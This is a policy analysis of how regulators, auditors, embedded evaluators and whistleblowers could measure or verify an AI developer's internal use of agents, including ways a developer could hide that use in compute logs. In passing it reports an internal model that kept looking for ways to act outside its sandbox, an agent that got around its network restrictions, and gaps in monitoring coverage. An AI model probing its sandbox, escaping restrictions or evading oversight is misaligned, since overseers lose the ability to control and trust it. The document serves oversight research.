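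| Training, experiments and other work | 120 MW | 5.8 MW | 58 MW |

To detect 20 MW of internal use, an outsider would have to know total capacity to within 0.6 per cent and each of the other inputs to within about 1.2 per cent. OpenAI's capacity has roughly tripled each year, and a 1,000 MW fleet growing that fast adds about 21 MW a week. A figure for total capacity that was one week out of date would therefore be off by as much as the internal use.

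Detecting 200 MW is more realistic. The outsider would need to know the total to within about 6 per cent. If customers and other work took 400 MW each, it would also need to know each of those figures to within about 14 per cent. An authority could get close to the required precision for the total by collecting meter readings from every site and invoices from cloud companies. Cloud companies could also tell it how much capacity they used to serve the developer's models to their own customers.

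Even with better information about customers and total capacity, an authority would need an accurate estimate of training and experiments. If it reduced the errors for customers and total capacity to 10 MW each, but still had an error of 120 MW for training and experiments, the residual would have an error of about 121 MW. Outsiders relying on Anthropic's accounts would have a similar problem. If spending shares matched power shares, a 1,000 MW fleet divided like Anthropic's would have at least 660 MW for training, research and internal use. Finding 20 MW within that would require an estimate of training and research accurate to about 10 MW, or 1.5 per cent, and only the developer is likely to have records that good.

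Outsiders could try to measure changes in the residual instead. Errors that stay the same each quarter, such as always leaving out one site, would then cancel out. But Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. When that ratio changes so much, an apparent jump in internal use could easily come from a change in prices, efficiency or customers' habits.

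### Hardware suited to inference

If training and inference needed different chips, purchases might reveal which one a buyer had planned. Amazon, for example, makes a chip called Inferentia as well as Trainium, and Epoch AI includes both in its ownership data. A large order for chips designed only for inference would be good evidence that the buyer planned to run models.

The reverse conclusion, that chips capable of training are being used for training, is much weaker, because developers also run models on them. Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs and both Nvidia and AMD accelerators. It treats this capacity as one pool and assigns it wherever it will be most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

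Fast memory is another possible clue. Decode depends on it, so a developer expecting a lot of inference has reason to choose machines with more memory and faster access to it. Agents with long histories add to that reason because they need more stored results. But customers also run such agents, and developers run them to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. Even an outsider who knew that a developer had bought 500 MW of machines solely for inference couldn't tell who would use them.

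A purchase is evidence of internal use only if a developer with heavy internal use is more likely to make it than one without. Buying inference hardware is therefore weak evidence while customers want more inference than developers can supply. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", so it would have reason to buy more inference capacity even if its staff used none.

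The amounts are also small compared with other spending. At 1.1 kW per accelerator, 20 MW supports about 18,000 accelerators, which would cost about $40 million a month at the earlier assumption of $3 an hour each. That is about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill, which averaged $3.3 billion a month. A developer could also take the accelerators from its existing pool without placing an order.

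Purchases of long-distance fibre are even weaker evidence of internal use, which needs very little of it. A large order for optical equipment to connect two data centres would be better evidence of plans to train a model across them, but not proof, because a cloud company might want the same link for backups or other customers.

### What a large cluster order reveals about training

An order for one large cluster can alert outsiders to a possible training run long before anyone switches the machines on. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. A developer that orders hundreds of thousands of accelerators for one site, with fast links between them, would be able to carry out a very large synchronous run. An authority that learned of the order could arrange inspections or install meters before training began.

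Outsiders can sometimes estimate a data centre's computing capacity and infer who uses it. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus of Project Rainier, Amazon's programme to supply data centres to Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the only or main user because news outlets have widely reported that Amazon built the campus for Anthropic.

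This is enough to estimate the largest training run the campus could support. An H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If training used 30 per cent of that speed, the campus could do 10²⁷ operations in about six weeks. The agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap training runs at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. An authority could therefore conclude from the number of chips alone that the campus could break any of these limits, but it would need other evidence to show that Anthropic had broken one.

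Outsiders can infer almost no useful limit on internal use from the same number of chips, because Anthropic's agents could be using the whole campus or none of it, and they could run on the company's other capacity instead.

Purchases may give less warning of training in future if developers rent more existing clusters. Anthropic expects to use more short-term computing in the near term. Its SpaceXAI contract allows either side to cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, so large clusters could get new tenants within months. An authority watching only new chip orders might miss this, although the cloud company would still have a contract naming the new tenant.

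## What only the developer's own records and staff can show

Outsiders who work from purchases and accounts have to estimate internal use by subtraction, but a developer can look it up. Its systems record who requested each job because the developer has to bill customers, divide machines among research teams and restrict access to unreleased models.

### Records that name the user

Three kinds of record help to answer "for whom":

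- A request log lists each request to a model, with the account that sent it and the number of tokens.
- Scheduler records come from the software that assigns jobs to accelerators. They give each job's owner, the machines it used and how long it ran.
- An access list names the accounts that may use each model.

For an unreleased model, the scheduler records and the access list are enough to identify internal use. If only staff and a few outside testers have access, nearly all of the model's accelerator time is internal use, so nobody has to read the requests. The same is true of special versions of public models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request.

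A model that staff and customers share takes more work. The request log names the accounts, but one batch mixes many accounts, so the log doesn't directly give the accelerator time each one used. The scheduler records give the accelerator time for the whole replica. An analyst has to combine the two:

internal accelerator-hours = accelerator-hours of the model's replicas × internal share of the work

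The internal share of use depends on how the analyst counts tokens. Suppose staff account for 2 per cent of the tokens that need full processing. If stored results cover 95 per cent of staff tokens, because agents keep rereading their histories, but only 80 per cent of customers' tokens, staff send about 7.5 per cent of all tokens. An analyst who counted every token equally would report an internal share nearly four times as large as one who counted only fully processed tokens, even if both used the same accurate log.

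A dishonest log is a bigger problem, because the developer writes it. An employee can hold an ordinary customer account, as the OpenAI engineer with 100 agents showed, and a "customer" can be a firm the developer controls. Every credential in the log could be genuine while its "internal" or "external" label is wrong. An outsider has to trust the developer or get enough access to check its records against something the developer doesn't control.

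### Logging every accelerator-hour

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes turning these records into a regular public account of how a developer uses its computing power. The aim is to verify a slowdown in which a company moves computing power from making its models more capable to serving customers. In the paper's example, the share used for research that improves capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and the share used to serve customers is 51 per cent.

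The company would log every accelerator-hour as research and development, external inference, internal inference, or monitoring. Entries for internal and external inference have almost the same fields. Both record the credential, accelerator type, time, model, number of tokens, and whether the output feeds into training, and both usually include a transcript. The internal entry also links to any research jobs the model launched, and each research job links back to the agent that started it.

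With these pointers, an auditor could follow a single instruction from an engineer through the agents and experiments it set off. This addresses a difficulty that Kwon and Casper raise. Inside a company, it is hard to say where an AI system begins and ends, because one system can call others, change code they depend on and launch training runs.

The company would then convert all its accelerator-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and use AI and human reviewers to sort the work by purpose. Dean and Larsen give an example of what it might publish every two weeks:

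| Use | Share of computing |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64 per cent |
| Serving customers | 19 per cent |
| Customer requests later used in training | 2 per cent |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 per cent |
| Other research | 4 per cent |
| Idle | 7 per cent |

The log has a separate line for internal inference, but the example does not. Dean and Larsen divide internal inference by purpose, into work that improves capabilities and safety work that doesn't, so most of it would probably be counted in the 64 per cent. That division suits a rule about the pace of research, but a rule about internal use would need another line in the published table. Anthropic's prospectus would also need another line to separate internal use from training and research.

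Even that line would cover more than internal agents, because Dean and Larsen count evaluations, coding agents and reinforcement-learning rollouts as internal inference. If the example fleet used 80 MW for rollouts and 20 MW for agents, the line would read 100 MW, and stopping all the agents would reduce it by only a fifth. Monitoring the agents would also take compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute for its new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the inference being monitored. At that rate, monitoring 20 MW of agents would take another 4 MW, which would appear under monitoring.

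### Checking the log for false entries

An auditor can start by checking that the log is complete. The example fleet has about 900,000 accelerators, so a two-week log should account for about 300 million accelerator-hours. Internal agents at 2 per cent of the fleet would take 6 million of them. To hide those hours, the developer would have to leave some machines out of the log or mislabel the work.

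A developer could, for example, label the agents' hours as idle time. At 7 per cent, idle time would cover 21 million accelerator-hours, more than three times the agents' total. Dean and Larsen include spare machines, breakdowns and new racks that haven't started work, and a real fleet will have all of these. But a busy accelerator draws much more power than an idle one, so measuring the power drawn by a sample of supposedly idle chips could show that they were in use.

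A developer could more easily hide internal inference by labelling it customer serving, because the chips really are running inference and a power probe can't contradict the label. Transcripts would help an auditor judge whose work it was, but some customers use AI services under zero data retention, so the developer doesn't keep their prompts and answers. Dean and Larsen's log would still have the account, model, token count and accelerator time for these requests. They treat classifying this computing as a separate problem.

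Suppose 100 MW of the example fleet's customer serving is under zero data retention. If the developer falsely counted its 20 MW of internal agents in that category, the total would rise by a fifth, which a fast-growing company could easily explain as new business. An auditor could make this deception harder by comparing the token counts with invoices and bank payments, or by asking the customers. However, a friendly company could buy the service and use it to do the developer's research.

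Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a company under such a limit would have strong reasons to get around it. They worry most about two workarounds that might not require an explicit lie: using computing outside the company and classifying capabilities work as something else. Staff could, for example, use the same model through a cloud company that sells access to it. Dean and Larsen want each report to state that the company isn't using either workaround, so that doing so would also make the report false. They suggest publishing the reports first through the safety framework that California requires, then through a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures.

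They would also have the company describe perhaps 30 projects not classed as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they use. If misfiled projects used a tenth of that computing, the chance of drawing at least one would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. If they used a fiftieth, the chance would be 45 per cent. Someone would still have to recognise a misfiled project from its description. Because the sample covers only research projects, it would also miss internal agents disguised as customers.

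### Whether 6 per cent is good enough

Dean and Larsen claim that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even when a company is under significant pressure to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's computing, the error for the example fleet would be 60 MW. The fleet's internal agents use 20 MW, so the developer could then report no internal use and stay within the error.

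The claim could also mean that each category is accurate to within 6 per cent of its own size, in which case internal use of 20 MW would be uncertain by only 1.2 MW. But the main danger is that a company moves work from one category to another, and nothing limits such a move to a small fraction of the smaller category. The first reading is therefore safer for judging whether an audit could find internal use.

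An error of 60 MW is much smaller than the 217 MW standard error of the residual estimate, and small enough to confirm the slowdown that Dean and Larsen describe. A fall in capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent is 46 percentage points, nearly eight times the error. If internal agents grew to 300 MW, an audit could also confirm that a developer had cut them by half. Their share today is estimated at 2 per cent of the fleet, so the error would have to be well under 2 per cent of the fleet to show that they are in use at all, and around 0.2 per cent to show that a developer had cut their use by nine-tenths.

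The difficulty in measuring internal use is knowing whether each accelerator-hour is labelled with its true user. If an auditor picked 10,000 accelerator-hours at random and correctly identified the user of each, internal use of 2 per cent would appear in about 200 of them, give or take 14, for an estimate of 2 ± 0.14 per cent. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but it would not correct the error from false labels.

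### What the law requires developers to disclose

Dean and Larsen's scheme is a proposal, and existing laws ask for much less. Kwon and Casper compared three sets of rules and a US federal bill as they stood in January 2026:

| Rules | How they reach internal use | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
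| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries on internal use, incident reports within 15 days, protection for some whistleblowers | No register of developers and no independent verification |
| New York's RAISE Act | Quarterly summaries on internal use, incident reports within 72 hours, a register of developers | No whistleblower protection and no independent verification |
| Federal bill (AIREA) | Would let regulators request code, data and weights | Enforcement begins only when a company releases a system |

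The EU AI Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper consider this exception narrow, but they describe key parts of the Act's scope as untested. The exception's boundary matters a great deal for agents that do AI research. For models that stay in-house, the main document is the company's general safety framework. A company has to reassess a high-risk model when its capabilities change materially, but the company decides what counts as material.

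The California and New York laws explicitly mention internal use, but they apply some duties to models that a company uses "extensively" inside without defining the word. Neither law specifies which changes to a system require a new disclosure between reports. This matters more for internal models than for products, because a company can keep changing an internal model without ever reaching a release date.

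The quarterly summaries go to the authorities in confidence and cover risk but omit the underlying evaluation data. A company could describe the dangers of its internal agents without reporting how many accelerator-hours they use. An official checking a promise to stop running those agents would then have no baseline.

Officials would learn from New York's register which companies to ask, but not which models those companies have. OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that it started reinforcement learning in May and June on multiple research models it didn't intend to release. No product launch would have alerted outsiders to these models.

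Kwon and Casper describe the result as circular, because regulators need information to exercise oversight but can compel it only through oversight. They contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work inside the plants and can see monitoring data as it arrives. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

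### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but worked under escort on OpenAI-supplied devices that never left the building.

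The visit produced an estimate that power meters and satellites could not have provided. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, the researchers estimated that 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring, counting only models at GPT-5.5's level or above. The other 6 to 25 per cent was outside the system, so a company that measured internal use from its monitoring records would miss it. This is one reason to start from the scheduler's records of every machine.

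OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions, though they could in some earlier evaluations. Companies have some reason for such terms, since they fear evaluators could pass their secrets to competitors. But readers of the summary have to trust that OpenAI removed nothing that would have changed their view.

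A larger programme began on 16 November, when OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of that pledge, and quotes OpenAI's statement that the evaluators get some of the internal resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs.

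Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, one on internal deployment. It will test, among other claims, whether OpenAI's models haven't tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. It could do that without finding out how much internal use there is. To verify the amount of internal use, or that it had stopped, evaluators would need a different assignment and access to the request and scheduler records for the whole fleet.

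Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues rely heavily on human sources in their plan for verifying international agreements. Three of its six layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews of personnel, and the work of national intelligence agencies. The other three use features built into chips, taps on the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues think any one layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself.

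Employees know whether they are using a model, which makes them an obvious source of evidence about internal use. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, whereas Baker and colleagues expect chip and sensor checks to remain open to evasion until research on them has made substantial progress.

A breach is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If *n* people know and each has an independent chance *p* of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose a developer promised to stop its internal agents but kept 30,000 running, with each employee supervising 100. At least 300 people would know. Even if each had only a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 95 per cent.

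If only ten people knew, because they had disguised the work in the log and the agents needed hardly any supervision, the chance that one of them would report the breach would fall to about 10 per cent. Employees also don't decide independently whether to report. They share managers, shares in the company and a fear of being sued, and they may all come to believe that the breach is justified. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblowing would be, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. More capable agents could make whistleblowing less effective by reducing the number of people who have to know.

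Interviews don't depend on employees coming forward. An inspector could choose employees at random, ask which models they used last week, and compare the answers with the request log. Contradictions would be useful evidence, but the method fails if staff can lie convincingly. Better lie detection might help, though Baker and colleagues warn that people could abuse it. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources or intercept messages without the developer's permission, but other countries may find it hard to check what an agency claims to have learned.

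### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI restricted its internal use of models several times in 2026, which provides a practical test of what outsiders can confirm. In July, thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* discussed OpenAI's account of temporarily taking one internal model offline to build new safeguards. According to OpenAI, earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it.

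OpenAI imposed the next restriction after the attack on Hugging Face, pausing inference with its frontier models in research clusters for any job that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. On 18 August, when it announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning, its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and product work did too.

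The broadest pause came after an agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September. It included both training and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for OpenAI's most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. This would cover most work by agents running on those models, but not an engineer asking one of them a question without tools, or agents running on an older model.

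To check such a promise, an outsider would have to know which model was running, who was using it, and whether it was using tools. Dean and Larsen's log would record the model and the account, but it has no separate field for tools, so an auditor would probably have to look for tool use in the transcripts.

The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to the company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those 22 days, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the original incident to 2 September, 18 days too early.

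All three reports of the restart rely on OpenAI's account, and none cites an outside check that the pause took place. For the summer restrictions, OpenAI published the figures described earlier on how it reassigned its GPUs. These figures are consistent with its account and more informative than an announcement alone, but they also come from OpenAI.

METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, probably while some of the restrictions applied. But they were examining the monitoring system as it had been on or before 21 July, so their findings don't confirm the pause. OpenAI later told them it had fixed the flaws they found in its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified the fixes.

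There are reasons to believe OpenAI. Its researchers would have quickly noticed whether their best agents had stopped, so a false announcement would have been risky. The company was also admitting to failures that it could have described less fully. These reasons would be weaker if a competitor had paused in return, or if a regulator had ordered the pause and could fine OpenAI for breaking it.

OpenAI's frontier models have been back in internal use since October, with tighter limits on their internet access. The four evaluation organisations arrived after the restart, so they couldn't observe the pause. They could reconstruct it from dated scheduler records and transcripts if OpenAI gave them access. If Apollo Research learned only from employees that the agents had stopped, it would need OpenAI's attestation before publishing the finding.
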